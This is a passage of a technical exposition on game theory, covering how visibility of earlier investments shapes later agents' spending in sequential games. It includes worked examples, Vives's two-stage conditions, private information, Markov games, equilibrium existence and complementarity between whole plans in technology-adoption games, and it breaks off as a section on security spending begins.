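In the liability chain, letting the assembler see the supplier's spending changed nothing, because the supplier had no stake in what the assembler did. Visibility matters when earlier agents have a stake in what later ones do. If two agents' investments are complements and each agent benefits from the other's investment, visibility can raise spending by both. With three agents, visibility can make the second spend less when the first spends more, even though the same payoffs would make a simultaneous game supermodular.

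### Spending to induce spending

Two agents spend a and b, each between 0 and 1. The first gets 0.4a + ab − a² and the second gets 0.4b + ab − b². Both cross-derivatives equal 1, so the investments are complements, and each agent's spending also helps the other.

If they choose at the same time, the first agent's best response is 0.2 + b/2 and the second's is 0.2 + a/2. In the only equilibrium, each spends 0.4 and gets 0.16.

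Now let the first agent, the leader, spend where the second, the follower, can see it. Folding back begins with the follower, which will spend 0.2 + a/2. Putting this into the leader's payoff gives

0.4a + a(0.2 + a/2) − a² = 0.6a − a²/2,

which is highest at a = 0.6. The follower then spends 0.5. The leader gets 0.18 and the follower gets 0.25, so both are better off than when they chose together.

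To see why the leader spends more, let r(a) be the follower's response. The leader's payoff is u₁(a, r(a)), and it changes with a at the rate

∂u₁/∂a + (∂u₁/∂b) r′(a).

The first term is the direct incentive, which is what the leader gains from spending more if the follower's spending stays fixed. The second is the inducement effect, which is how much the leader gains from each extra unit the follower spends, multiplied by how much more the follower spends for each extra unit from the leader. When both spend 0.4, the direct incentive is zero but the inducement effect is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the leader gains by spending more. When the leader spends 0.6, the direct incentive is −0.3 and the inducement effect is 0.3. The two cancel, so the leader stops there.

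The inducement effect depends on the follower seeing how much the leader actually spends. If the follower merely expected the leader to spend 0.6, it would spend 0.5, but the leader would then do better by spending only 0.45, for a payoff of 0.2025. The follower would anticipate this, and both would go back to spending 0.4. The leader's spending must also be hard to undo, or the leader could show the follower 0.6 and withdraw some of it later.

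The follower gains more than the leader because it gets a more generous partner and can still choose what is best for itself, while the leader gives up some of its own payoff to encourage the follower. The follower does at least as well as the leader whenever the two have the same payoff function, each benefits from the other's spending, and the follower's amount b is no more than the leader's amount a. This is because the follower could also spend a, and its partner would then be spending a, while the leader's partner spends only b. Each agent in the example would therefore rather go second, although both prefer either order to choosing at the same time.

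Moving first cannot hurt a leader if the follower has a single best response to each amount the leader could invest. The leader can always choose its amount from an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and the follower will respond with its own amount from the same equilibrium. In the railroad game with three levels, a railroad that builds first chooses level 2, the steel company matches it, and both get a payoff of 2. Moving in turn removes the two worse equilibria, as it also does in a later example about airlines.

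Neither outcome in the two-mover example is efficient, however. If both agents spent 1, each would get 0.4.

### When the leader holds back

The inducement effect can also reduce the leader's spending. Its sign depends on whether the follower's spending helps or hurts the leader, and on whether the follower responds to more spending with more or less:

| | Follower spends more when the leader does | Follower spends less when the leader does |
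|---|---|---|
| Follower's spending helps the leader | Leader spends more than if unseen (fat cat) | Leader spends less (lean and hungry look) |
| Follower's spending hurts the leader | Leader spends less (puppy dog) | Leader spends more (top dog) |

The animal names come from *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1984), which is about how much an established firm should invest before it competes with a new rival. A firm that has advertised heavily, for example, may have so many loyal customers that it does not want to cut its price, and its rival can then charge more too. The names fit the table when the two agents affect each other in the same direction. The leader in the two-mover example is a fat cat. Bulow and colleagues found that firms may deliberately underinvest when their actions are complements. That result belongs in the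 lower left cell, where a more aggressive rival hurts the firm.

In one case from the upper right cell, the leader gets 0.8a − a² + 0.4b and the follower gets 0.8b − ab − b² + a. Each benefits from the other's spending, but the follower's best response is 0.4 − a/2, which falls as the leader spends more. If the follower cannot see the leader's spending, the leader spends 0.4 and the follower spends 0.2. If the follower can see it, the leader shifts part of the burden to the follower by cutting its own spending to 0.3, which leads the follower to spend 0.25. The leader's payoff rises from 0.24 to 0.25, and the follower's falls from 0.44 to about 0.36.

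Even when investments are complements, a stronger incentive to invest can reduce the leader's spending if the follower observes that spending. In the first example, limiting the follower's spending to 0.5 changes neither outcome. Suppose a government then pays the follower 0.2 for each unit it spends. If the agents choose at the same time, the follower's spending rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the leader's from 0.4 to 0.45, as the theorem of Milgrom and Roberts implies. If the leader moves first, its spending falls from 0.6 to 0.45, while the follower's stays at 0.5. With the subsidy, the follower reaches its limit once the leader spends 0.4. Spending more than that cannot induce the follower to spend more, so the leader chooses the amount that is best for itself given that the follower spends 0.5. The theorem therefore does not extend to games with observed moves.

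### Adding a third agent

With two movers, the follower's response depends only on the follower's own payoff, so increasing differences are enough to make the follower invest more when the leader does. A third mover complicates this because the middle agent, in responding to the first, also considers how the last will respond to both.

Let the three agents spend x, y and z in that order, with everyone seeing all earlier spending. The middle agent's payoff is m(x, y, z), and the last agent's best response is r(x, y). With that response substituted in, the middle agent maximizes

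V(x, y) = m(x, y, r(x, y)).

Using subscripts for derivatives, its marginal payoff is

V_y = m_y + m_z r_y.

The two parts are again the direct incentive and the inducement effect. To find out whether the first agent's spending encourages the middle agent, differentiate with respect to x, keeping in mind that x also changes the last agent's response. The direct incentive changes by m_xy + m_yz r_x. The inducement effect changes by (m_xz + m_zz r_x) r_y + m_z r_xy. Altogether,

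V_xy = m_xy + m_yz r_x + m_xz r_y + m_zz r_x r_y + m_z r_xy.

| Term | Meaning for the middle agent |
|---|---|
| m_xy | The first agent's spending directly changes the return on the middle agent's spending |
| m_yz r_x | The first agent induces more spending by the last, which changes the return on the middle agent's spending |
| m_xz r_y | The first agent's spending changes how valuable the last agent's spending is |
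| m_zz r_x r_y | The first agent has already induced some spending by the last, which changes the value of inducing more |
| m_z r_xy | The first agent's spending changes how strongly the last agent reacts to the middle agent |

If every agent's payoff has increasing differences between its own spending and the others', then r_x and r_y are nonnegative, and so are the first two terms. The definition of a supermodular game doesn't fix the signs of the other three. The term m_xz relates two amounts that other agents choose, and the remaining two depend on the curvature of the middle agent's payoff and of the last agent's response.

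In the following case, the fifth term outweighs the rest. Let x and y lie between 0 and 1. The last agent gets

z(x + y − xy/2) − z²/2,

and the middle agent gets

z + 0.1xy − 0.2y − y²/2.

The last agent's gain from spending more rises with x at the rate 1 − y/2 and with y at the rate 1 − x/2, and both rates are at least one half. The middle agent's gain from spending more rises with x at the rate 0.1 and does not depend on z. So both payoffs have increasing differences in own and others' spending.

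The last agent's best response is z = x + y − xy/2. Substituting this into the middle agent's payoff gives

V(x, y) = x + 0.8y − 0.4xy − y²/2,

so the middle agent spends y = 0.8 − 0.4x. Its spending falls as the first agent's rises:

| First agent spends | Middle agent spends | Last agent spends | Middle agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

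The middle agent's direct incentive is 0.1x − 0.2 − y, which is negative at every positive y, so it would spend nothing if the last agent could not see its spending. It spends only because each unit leads the last agent to add 1 − x/2. When x rises from 0 to 1, the direct incentive rises by 0.1, but the amount induced per unit falls from 1 to 0.5. The five terms are 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5, which add up to −0.4.

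The first agent may respond by spending less. Suppose its payoff is y + 0.3x − x²/2, so that it benefits from the middle agent's spending. If the others could not see x, it would spend 0.3, and the middle agent, expecting this, would spend 0.68. If they can see x, each unit the first agent spends reduces the middle agent's spending by 0.4 units, which outweighs the direct gain of at most 0.3. The first agent therefore spends nothing, and the middle agent spends 0.8. This resembles a leader shifting the burden to a follower, but here no agent's payoff makes its own spending a substitute for anyone else's.

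### Vives's conditions for two stages

Vives (2006), in *Strategic Complementarities in Multi-Stage Games*, gave conditions under which complementarity survives folding back. The journal version appeared in 2009. Vives and Vravosinos state them for games with two stages, in which agents see everyone's first-stage actions before choosing again. Each payoff must have increasing differences in every pair of variables, including pairs of other agents' actions. Two further conditions then ensure that each agent's first-stage payoff, after folding back, has increasing differences too:

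- The agent's payoff rises with each second-stage action of every other agent, and is convex in it, so that each extra unit is worth at least as much as the one before.
- Each second-stage equilibrium action of the other agents is supermodular in the first-stage actions, so that one agent's first-stage spending does not weaken the response to another's.

This applies to three movers when x and y are placed in the first stage and z in the second. The middle agent takes x as given whether it sees x or correctly expects it, so its folded-back payoff V(x, y) is the same either way. The first three terms of V_xy are nonnegative because of increasing differences in every pair, the fourth because of convexity, and the fifth because of the remaining requirements.

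The case above violates the condition on the last agent's response, since r_xy = −1/2. As written, it also violates the requirement on pairs of variables, because the cross-derivative of the last agent's payoff in x and y is −z/2. The second violation doesn't affect behavior, because if z is at most 2, adding xy to the last agent's payoff removes the violation without changing what the last agent does, and the middle agent still spends 0.8 − 0.4x.

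It is also easy to break the other conditions. In both of the following examples, the simultaneous game is supermodular:

- The last agent gets z(x + y) − z²/2, so it spends x + y. The middle agent gets 2z − z²/2 − y − y²/2, so it benefits less and less from each extra unit of z. It spends (1 − x)/2, because the first agent has already induced much of the spending it wanted. Here convexity fails.
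- The last agent gets zy − z²/2, so it spends y. The middle agent gets z(1 − x) − y²/2, so the last agent's work helps it mainly when the first agent has done little. It spends 1 − x. Here the middle agent's payoff lacks increasing differences in x and z.

Convexity is a strong requirement for agents that guard against losses, because each additional precaution by someone else usually helps less. But whether it holds depends on how the modeler measures spending. Suppose the last agent spends z to succeed with probability s = √z and gets (x + y)s − z. It chooses s = (x + y)/2. If the middle agent gets 1 when the last agent succeeds, its benefit is concave in the money z, so Vives's convexity condition fails. If the modeler measures spending by the probability s instead, the benefit and the last agent's response are both linear, and all the conditions hold. This benefit contributes zero to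 V_xy in both cases. When the modeler uses money, the fourth and fifth terms are nonzero but cancel. In general, changing how z is measured shifts value between those two terms without changing their sum.

The condition on responses is harder to check than increasing differences. If u is the last agent's payoff and its best response is inside the permitted range, differentiating u_z = 0 with respect to x and then y gives

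r_xy = −(u_xyz + u_xzz r_y + u_yzz r_x + u_zzz r_x r_y) / u_zz.

The sign of r_xy therefore depends on third derivatives, which increasing differences do not restrict. If the last agent's payoff is quadratic, all its third derivatives are zero, so the agent's response is linear and the fifth term disappears. A modeler who assumes quadratic payoffs for convenience also rules out the kind of failure seen in the three-mover case.

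Vives's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for complementarity. If we replace 0.1xy in the middle agent's payoff with 0.6xy, the last agent's response still violates them. But V_xy is now 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the middle agent spends 0.8 + 0.1x, which rises with x. A modeler who finds a violation should add up the five terms in V_xy before concluding that complementarity fails.

For games with more than two stages, *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games* (2009) describes the past by state variables, such as each agent's accumulated investment. Equilibrium actions rise with the state if the rule that turns today's actions and state into tomorrow's state is increasing and supermodular, the equilibrium in each stage is continuous and supermodular in the state, and further convexity requirements hold. With every added stage, the modeler must check the curvature of responses derived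 by backward induction. Alternatively, the modeler can impose single crossing directly in every part of the game, as in Echenique's definition, which the next section covers.

### Private information

Agents often know things about themselves that others do not, such as how much they would lose from a failure. Game theorists call this private knowledge an agent's type. They then ask whether there is an equilibrium in monotone strategies, in which agents with higher types take higher actions.

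In one-round games, supermodular payoffs and independent types are enough for an equilibrium in which each agent's action rises with its type. Types are independent when one agent's type reveals nothing about another's. In 2020, Mensch gave sufficient conditions for such an equilibrium in games with several periods, but Vives and Vravosinos report that these are much more restrictive than the conditions for one-round games. With three or more periods, supermodular payoffs and independent types no longer guarantee even that an agent's best response rises with its type.

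Two periods are easier because the leader's type θ enters only the leader's own comparison. Suppose that the follower's response r(x) rises with x, and the leader considers raising x to x′. Its gain is

u(x′, r(x′), θ) − u(x, r(x), θ).

The leader's action and the follower's response are both at least as high in the first part. If a higher type raises the value of each, it also raises the gain, so higher types choose higher actions regardless of the curvature of r.

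With three periods, the middle agent may spend less when the first agent spends more, as in the earlier case. Suppose the first agent spends x, the middle agent spends y, and the first agent's payoff is θy + 0.5x − x²/2, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the first agent knows it. The other agents' payoffs don't depend on θ, so the middle agent still spends 0.8 − 0.4x. The first agent then spends 0.5 − 0.4θ, which is 0.5 when θ = 0 and 0.1 when θ = 1. A higher θ makes y more valuable to the first agent and never directly reduces the return on x, yet the first agent spends less because its spending lowers y.

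Private information also causes a separate problem when the follower cares about the leader's type, because the leader's spending can then signal that type. The assembler described earlier spends q²/4 million when it expects a good part with probability q. Its supplier may have a safe process, which delivers a good part 90% of the time and cannot be improved, or a risky one, for which spending raises the chance of a good part from 30% to 60%. If the assembler knows the process is risky, it raises its own spending from 22,500 to 90,000 when the supplier spends. But if it does not know, and only suppliers with risky processes find spending worthwhile, it will take spending as a sign of risk. It then spends less when the supplier has spent (90,000) than when the supplier has not (202,500).

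### What extra assumptions buy in Markov games

In a Markov game, agents act in many rounds, and a state summarizes everything about the past that affects current and future payoffs. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which each agent's action depends only on the current state, or on the state and the date if there is a last round.

Watanabe and Yamashita (2017), in *Existence of a Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Markov Games with Strategic Complementarities*, note that a game with complementarity in every round may not have it as a whole, and may then have no pure-strategy equilibrium, meaning one in which no player randomizes. They give eight conditions that guarantee such an equilibrium when there are finitely many rounds, states and actions. Four require payoffs to rise with the state and other players' actions and to have the usual complementarities. The other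 four place parallel requirements on the probabilities of reaching higher states.

The conditions on probabilities replace Vives's requirements on curvature. Suppose the state is a single number from 0 to K, and let W(k) be an agent's expected future payoff from state k. Before the next state is known, the agent expects

W(0) + Σₖ [W(k) − W(k − 1)] × P(next state is at least k),

where the sum runs from 1 to K. If W rises with the state, every bracket is nonnegative. If every probability in the sum also has increasing differences in the agents' actions, so does the whole expression, whether W is convex or not.

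This rules out some natural models of investment. Suppose that two agents each add 0 or 1 to a common stock, and the next state is the total. One agent's contribution raises the probability that the stock is at least 1 from zero to one if the other adds 0, but has no effect on it if the other adds 1. Increasing differences fail, so the theorem does not cover a stock that is just the sum of contributions. Where the theorem applies, it gives an equilibrium in which actions and payoffs rise with the state.

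With infinitely many rounds, Curtat's 1996 theorem also gives a Markov perfect equilibrium in which strategies rise with the state. The theorem assumes smooth payoffs and a dominant diagonal, which makes the equilibrium unique, as it does in one-round games. Watanabe and Yamashita's conditions allow several equilibria.

Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2014), in *A constructive study of Markov equilibria in stochastic games with strategic complementarities*, drop the dominant diagonal condition but restrict how the state changes. Actions can affect the probability that the next state is drawn from each of several fixed distributions. The remaining probability leads to a worst state where everyone gets zero. In their example, two partners each choose whether to put effort into a partnership. If only one does, the partnership is a quarter as likely to continue as when both do, and if neither does,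 it ends. The first partner's effort therefore adds one quarter of the maximum chance of continuing, and the second's adds three quarters.

Under these assumptions, the game has a highest and a lowest equilibrium in strategies that depend only on the state, and all other such equilibria lie between them. An analyst can compute both by repeatedly solving a one-round game, starting from the highest and lowest possible future payoffs. However, the equilibrium actions may not rise with the state.

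### Ties and the existence of equilibrium

Backward induction always produces an equilibrium when investors move one at a time and have finitely many possible moves. It can fail when they choose from a continuous range of amounts, because a small change in an earlier investor's spending can make a later investor's response jump.

The leader spends x, between 0 and 1. The follower sees x and then invests (y = 1) or declines (y = 0). It gains x − 1/2 from investing, so it invests if x is above 1/2, declines if x is below 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2. The leader gets 2y − x.

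If the follower declines at the tie, the leader has no best choice. It gets 1.49 by spending 0.51, 1.499 by spending 0.501, and always more by moving closer to one half. But at one half the follower declines, and the leader gets −0.5. If the follower invests at the tie, the leader spends exactly one half and gets 1.5. The game therefore has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and in any such equilibrium the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favor. Researchers often build this tie-breaking rule into the solution of leader-follower games, known as Stackelberg games. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) uses the standard name "strong" for an equilibrium with this rule.

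The tie-break makes little practical difference in this example. If amounts come in steps of 0.01 and the follower declines when indifferent, the leader spends 0.51 and loses only 0.01 compared with the favorable tie-break. But a modeler who substitutes the wrong selection of best responses into the leader's payoff may wrongly conclude that no equilibrium exists.

Harris (1985), in *Existence and Characterization of Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, proved that an equilibrium exists when payoffs are continuous, the set of possible histories is compact, and any action available after one history has close counterparts after nearby histories. Hellwig and Leininger (1987), in *On the existence of subgame-perfect equilibrium in infinite-action games of perfect information*, proved existence for similar games. According to He and Sun (2020), in *Dynamic games with (almost)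 perfect information*, the key step in both proofs is showing that the set of equilibrium outcomes or payoffs is upper hemicontinuous. This means roughly that as earlier moves approach a limit, any limit of the corresponding equilibrium outcomes or payoffs belongs to the set at that limit.

With two movers, we can consider every pair (x, y) in which y is a best response to x, rather than fixing one response for the follower in advance. Because payoffs are continuous, the limit of any convergent sequence of such pairs is also such a pair. In the example, the pairs (0.51, 1), (0.501, 1) and so on approach (0.5, 1), which is therefore in the set. A continuous payoff reaches its maximum on a bounded set that contains its limits, so some pair is best for the leader. The leader chooses the x in that pair, and the follower plans to respond to it with the y.

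With three agents, a tie-break that suits one earlier agent may hurt another. Suppose the agents invest x, y and z in turn, the last agent gains x + y − 1 from investing, and the middle agent gets y − 2z. The middle agent wants to spend as much as it can without making the last agent invest. If the last agent invests at a tie, the middle agent has no best choice whenever x is below 1. If the last agent declines at a tie, the middle agent spends 1 − x. The last agent must therefore decline at a tie, even if the first agent would have liked it to invest.

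More generally, we can keep a path (x, y, z) if z is a best response for the last agent and the middle agent could not gain by switching to another amount y′, given that the last agent would then break any tie against the middle agent. At least one such path follows every x, since the path that is best for the middle agent always qualifies. Under Harris's assumptions, the set of these paths also contains its limits, so the first agent can choose its favorite. Harris's proof likewise constructs a set of histories and shows that it contains exactly the equilibrium paths.

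How the last agent breaks ties may thus depend on whether the middle agent has deviated, even if the deviation doesn't affect the last agent's own payoff. Hellwig and Leininger, in *Markov-Perfect Equilibrium in Games of Perfect Information*, observe that the earlier existence results allow strategies to depend on the whole history, and ask when agents can instead use simpler strategies that depend only on the current state.

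An equilibrium may not exist if some agents move after seeing a chance event. He and Sun adapt an example by Luttmer and Mariotti in which one agent spends a and then another spends b, each between 0 and 1. A chance event follows, and two more agents respond to it. If a + b is below 2, the event favors one of the first two agents, and their payoffs are equally likely to be (2a, b) or (a, 2b), which average 1.5a and 1.5b. Both therefore want to spend nearly 1. But if both spend exactly 1, the event is always neutral and the later agents are indifferent. They can break the tie to give the first two agents (2, 1) or (1, 2), but no way of breaking it gives both of them 1.5.

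After seeing the first agent spend 1, the second agent has a best choice only if the later agents break ties so that the second gets at least 1.5, and the first then gets only 1. The first agent can get almost 1.5 by spending slightly less than 1, so it has no best choice. A public coin toss between (2, 1) and (1, 2) would solve the problem by giving each of the first two agents 1.5 on average.

Simultaneous moves within a stage can cause a similar problem. In *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, Robson, Harris and Reny (1995) found a simple game of this kind with no subgame-perfect equilibrium, and showed that adding a public random signal restores existence in a large class of games. He and Sun proved that no separate signal is needed if no single outcome of the chance events already in the game has positive probability.

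A chance event that occurs after everyone has invested does not cause this problem, because no agent can react to it. In the liability chain, for example, the modeler can replace the risk of failure with its expected cost and then apply Harris's theorem.

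## Complementarity between whole plans of action

The previous section compared actions within one plan, where complementarity means that a later agent spends more after an earlier one has spent more. Complementarity between whole plans is stronger. It requires that when one agent's plan rises, the other's best plan rises or stays the same. If this holds throughout a game, the subgame-perfect equilibria include a highest and a lowest one, as the equilibria of a one-round supermodular game do. But few games meet this condition, and a game can fail it even when the later agent always spends more after the earlier one has spent more.

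### What makes one plan higher than another

A history is the sequence of actions that agents have taken so far. In *Extensive games*, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a firm that can enter a market or stay out. If it enters, the existing firm either fights or cooperates. The game has five histories: the start, the point after entry, and the three ways the game can end. An agent's plan lists an action for each history at which that agent has to move.

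A plan of action specifies a choice after every possible history, including those that the agent's own choices rule out. Suppose two firms each decide whether to adopt a new technology, see what the other decided, and then each choose low or high output. A firm that plans to keep its old technology must still work out what it would produce with the new one, because otherwise it could not tell whether keeping the old one is best. Its plan therefore has five entries, one for technology and four for output, one for each combination of the two firms' technology decisions.

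One plan is higher than another if none of its entries is lower and at least one is higher. With two options for each entry, there are 32 plans, and this order ranks only 211 of the 496 pairs. For example, it does not rank adopting the new technology and always producing little against keeping the old technology and always producing a lot.

A leader's best choice can fall when the follower's plan rises, even if the follower never invests less after the leader invests more. Suppose the leader can invest at a cost of 1 and gains 3 if the follower invests:

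| Follower's plan | Leader's payoff if it stays idle | Leader's payoff if it invests |
|---|---|---|
| Invest only if the leader does | 0 | 2 |
| Invest whatever the leader does | 3 | 2 |

Under the first plan, the follower invests only if the leader has invested. The second plan is higher because the follower also invests if the leader has stayed idle. The leader invests if the follower uses the first plan but stays idle if the follower uses the second. A subsidy that made the follower always invest would therefore stop the leader from investing.

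### The lattice of subgame-perfect equilibria

Echenique (2004), in *Extensive-form games and strategic complementarities*, applied the usual payoff conditions to whole plans. A subgame is a part of a game that starts at some history and can be analyzed as a game of its own. Echenique required every agent's payoff in every subgame to be quasisupermodular in the agent's own plan and to satisfy single crossing between that plan and the others' plans. He proved that the subgame-perfect equilibria of such a game form a nonempty complete lattice.

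The fixed points of ordinary best responses include Nash equilibria that depend on empty threats, so Echenique introduced a mapping whose fixed points are the subgame-perfect equilibria. It uses extended best responses, plans that are best responses to the others' plans in every subgame, including those the agents never reach.

The lattice result follows if best responses rise in every subgame. Let the others' plans rise from t to t′, and let a and b be extended best responses to t and t′ respectively. Taking the lower of a's and b's entries at each history gives one plan, and taking the higher gives another. Best responses rise in a subgame, in the sense of Topkis's theorem, if the lower plan is a best response to t there and the higher plan is a best response to t′. If this is true in every subgame, the two plans are extended best responses to t and t′ respectively. Extended best responses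 therefore rise too, and Zhou's extension of Tarski's theorem gives the lattice.

Feng and Sabarwal (2020), in *Strategic Complements in Two Stage, 2x2 Games*, point out that Echenique's proof requires only that best responses exist and rise in every subgame, and does not use the payoff conditions directly. This matters because the payoff conditions are hard to meet. According to Feng and Sabarwal, Echenique gave several examples of games that intuitively have complementarities but fail his definition, as well as simple games that cannot be turned into games that satisfy it, and concluded that the class of games that meet it is very restrictive.

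### A game of technology adoption

Feng and Sabarwal illustrate the gap between the payoff conditions and rising best responses with two firms that choose a technology and then an output. In the first stage, each firm gets 3 if both keep the old technology and −4 if both adopt the new one. If only one adopts, the adopter gets −3 and the other gets 1, because it benefits from the adopter's investment. Adding the second-stage payoffs gives these totals for either firm:

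| First-stage outcome | Own output low, other's low | Own low, other's high | Own high, other's low | Own high, other's high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 18 | 17 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the other firm adopts | 6 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Only this firm adopts | 2 | 7 | 10 | 16 |
| Both adopt | 4 | −4 | 1 | 13 |

Backward induction starts with the firms' output choices. If both firms kept the old technology, each produces little whatever the other does. If only one adopted the new technology, both produce a lot. If both adopted it, each wants to match the other's output, so there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both produce little and one in which both produce a lot.

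In the first stage, if the other firm keeps the old technology, a firm gets 18 by keeping it too and 16 by adopting. If the other firm adopts, it gets 15 by keeping and either 4 or 13 by adopting. Both firms therefore keep the old technology, produce little and each get 18.

The game has two subgame-perfect equilibria, which differ only in what the firms would produce if both had adopted. One is higher than the other, so they form a lattice. But the firms behave identically in both, so an observer couldn't tell which one they were playing.

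In this game, a firm's best response rises with the other firm's whole plan. Against any plan that starts with keeping the old technology, a firm does best to keep it too and produce little, which guarantees a payoff of at least 17, while adopting could yield at most 16. Against any plan that starts with adoption, the firm does best to keep the old technology and produce a lot, which guarantees at least 14, while adopting could yield at most 13. So when the other firm's plan rises, the firm's technology stays the same and its output stays the same or rises.

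Yet the payoffs are not quasisupermodular. Suppose the other firm plans to adopt and then produce little in every case. The next table shows a firm's payoff as it changes two entries of its own plan, with all its other output entries low:

| | Low output if only the other firm adopts | High output if only the other firm adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old technology | 6 | 14 |
| Adopt the new one | 4 | 4 |

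Planning to produce more raises the payoff by 8 if the firm keeps the old technology. If it adopts, the same change does nothing, because the history in which only the other firm adopts can no longer occur. Quasisupermodularity requires a strict gain from raising one entry to remain strict when another entry rises, so it fails. (Feng and Sabarwal write 15 where their payoff tables give 14, but the condition fails with either number.)

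### Why the payoff conditions almost never hold

The same conflict arises in nearly every game of this size. Raising a firm's planned output after a particular first-stage outcome affects its payoff only if that outcome occurs. Either firm can make that outcome possible or impossible by switching to adoption.

Consider the output a firm plans for the outcome in which only the other firm adopts. If this firm switches to adoption, that outcome becomes impossible, and any gain from higher output there falls to zero. Quasisupermodularity does not allow a strict gain to vanish in this way, so high output cannot be strictly better than low output. Now suppose this firm keeps the old technology and the other switches to adoption. The outcome becomes possible, so higher output there can now affect this firm's payoff. Under single crossing, a change that did not lower the payoff before the switch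 cannot lower it afterwards, so high output cannot be strictly worse either. The firm must therefore be indifferent between the two outputs, whatever the other firm produces.

Swapping the two conditions in the argument shows that the firm is also indifferent when it alone adopts. Its payoffs must therefore satisfy four exact equalities, so the games that meet the conditions have measure zero.

Reversing the order of one agent's actions can turn strategic substitutes into complements in a one-round game, so Feng and Sabarwal also checked whether it helps to allow payoffs that meet the standard conditions for substitutes. Those conditions make a firm indifferent after both firms keep and after both adopt, so the enlarged set of payoffs still has measure zero.

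A third firm makes the conditions stricter. There are eight first-stage outcomes, and each firm must be indifferent in the six where some firms adopt and others do not. A firm's output can have a strategic role only in the other two, where all three firms make the same choice.

### How common rising best responses are

Feng and Sabarwal characterize the two-firm games in which best responses rise, assuming that no two final outcomes give a firm the same payoff. When the rival keeps the old technology, one of the firm's two technologies must meet two conditions. Low output with that technology must give a higher payoff than high output with it, whatever the rival produces, and the worst payoff from low output with it must exceed the best payoff from the other technology. When the rival adopts the new technology, one of the firm's technologies must meet the same conditions with high and low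 output swapped. Finally, a firm that adopts when its rival keeps the old technology must also adopt when its rival adopts.

These are inequalities, so small changes in payoffs do not violate them, and the games that satisfy them have infinite measure. On this basis, Vives and Vravosinos describe the class of games with rising best responses as significantly richer than the class that meets the payoff conditions.

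Such games can be rare even though the set of them has infinite measure. Suppose that a firm's 16 total payoffs are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. The probability is then 1/24 that a given technology combined with low output meets the requirement against a rival that keeps its technology. The probability is the same for a given technology combined with high output against a rival that adopts. Three of the four pairs of technologies are allowed, so the firm's best responses rise with probability 3 × (1/24)² = 1/192. The probability that both firms' best responses rise is 1 in 36,864, compared with 9 in 16 in a one-round game with two actions each.

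The requirement is so strict because a best response to a whole plan can specify any action in situations that never arise. Suppose a firm always prefers to keep the old technology and produce a lot. If its rival also keeps the old technology, the firm's best plans specify high output after both keep. If the rival adopts the new technology, that situation never arises, so some of the firm's best plans specify low output there. Taking one plan of each kind and choosing the lower action at each entry gives a plan with low output after both keep, which is not a best response to a rival that keeps. Best responses therefore do not rise in Topkis's sense, even though the firm keeps the old technology and produces a lot whatever its rival does.

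If the rival can adopt none, part or all of the new technology, best responses between whole plans cannot rise unless there are ties. A best plan against a rival that adopts nothing can specify any output after partial adoption, so for best responses to rise from there, the best output after partial adoption must be high. A best plan against a rival that adopts everything can also specify any output after partial adoption, so the best output must also be low. Both can be true only if the firm is indifferent.

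Two rivals with two actions each create the same problem, because neither, one or both may adopt. Feng and Sabarwal's three-player examples therefore contain ties. In one, a large firm always competes mildly in the first stage. In the second stage, it competes mildly if both small rivals did so in the first, competes aggressively if both were aggressive, and is indifferent between the two if only one was. Feng and Sabarwal found a set of such games with infinite measure in a space of 56 dimensions for each player. But each player's payoffs in a three-player game have 64 dimensions, so this set has measure zero among all three-player games.

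Extended best responses avoid the problem because they also determine what a firm does after first-stage outcomes that are not reached. The firm that always prefers high output has only one extended best response, which is to produce a lot after every first-stage outcome. The lattice argument needs only extended best responses to rise, so it can apply even when best responses to whole plans do not rise. No simple payoff test for whether extended best responses rise is known beyond small or specially structured games, and Feng and Sabarwal call the general problem intractable.

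Without complementarity, the equilibria may have no useful order. In *Two Stage 2 × 2 Games With Strategic Substitutes and Strategic Heterogeneity*, Sabarwal and VuXuan (2018) studied games in which both agents have strategic substitutes, or one has substitutes and the other complements. The set of these games also has infinite measure, but in almost all of them no two subgame-perfect equilibria are comparable, so a game with several equilibria has no highest or lowest one.

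### When a modeler needs the stronger notion

If agents invest one at a time, each only once, a modeler usually does not need to compare whole plans. With finitely many possible amounts and no ties in payoffs, backward induction gives a single subgame-perfect equilibrium, so there are no other equilibria to rank it against. The modeler only has to check whether later investment rises with earlier investment, for example by using Vives's conditions in *Strategic complementarity in multi-stage games*.

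Actions that are complements within a period may still have the opposite effect over time. Vives and Vravosinos cite a 2004 model by Jun and Vives of two firms that compete continuously. When the firms compete in prices but find it costly to adjust production, their prices are complements at any moment, yet higher production by one firm today leads its rival to produce less later. A modeler therefore has to derive reactions over time rather than infer them from the payoffs within a period.

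The order on plans is useful when several agents act together in each stage and the later stages have more than one equilibrium. A modeler may then want to know whether there is a highest equilibrium plan for everyone, or whether a policy raises the whole range of equilibria. For this, extended best responses must rise both before and after the policy.

A subsidy can destroy this property. Suppose a government pays 3 to each firm that adopts in the technology game. A firm that adopts alone now gets 19, more than the 18 from keeping when its rival keeps. If the firms expect to produce a lot after both adopt, each gets 16 when both adopt, more than the 15 from keeping when its rival adopts, so both adopt. If they expect to produce little, each would get only 7 when both adopt, so exactly one firm adopts, and it could be either. The equilibrium in which both adopt is the highest, but there is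 no lowest one, because the two with a single adopter are not comparable and no equilibrium lies below both. A subsidy like this could not remove the lowest equilibrium of a one-round supermodular game.

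## Security spending with weak links, backups and tipping

Security investments can be complements or substitutes, depending on how the protections combine. If one careless guard among several is enough to let an intruder in, each guard has more reason to be careful when the others are, so their efforts are complements. If one careful guard is enough to stop the intruder, each has less reason to be careful when the others are, so their efforts are substitutes.

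### How protections combine

Suppose two firms depend on a shared system, and each can raise its effort from low to high. In the first two rows of the table, low effort is 0 and high effort is 1. In the last two rows, effort is the firm's probability of success, which rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

| How efforts combine | Improvement if the other's effort is low | Improvement if the other's effort is high | Cross-difference |
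|---|---|---|---|
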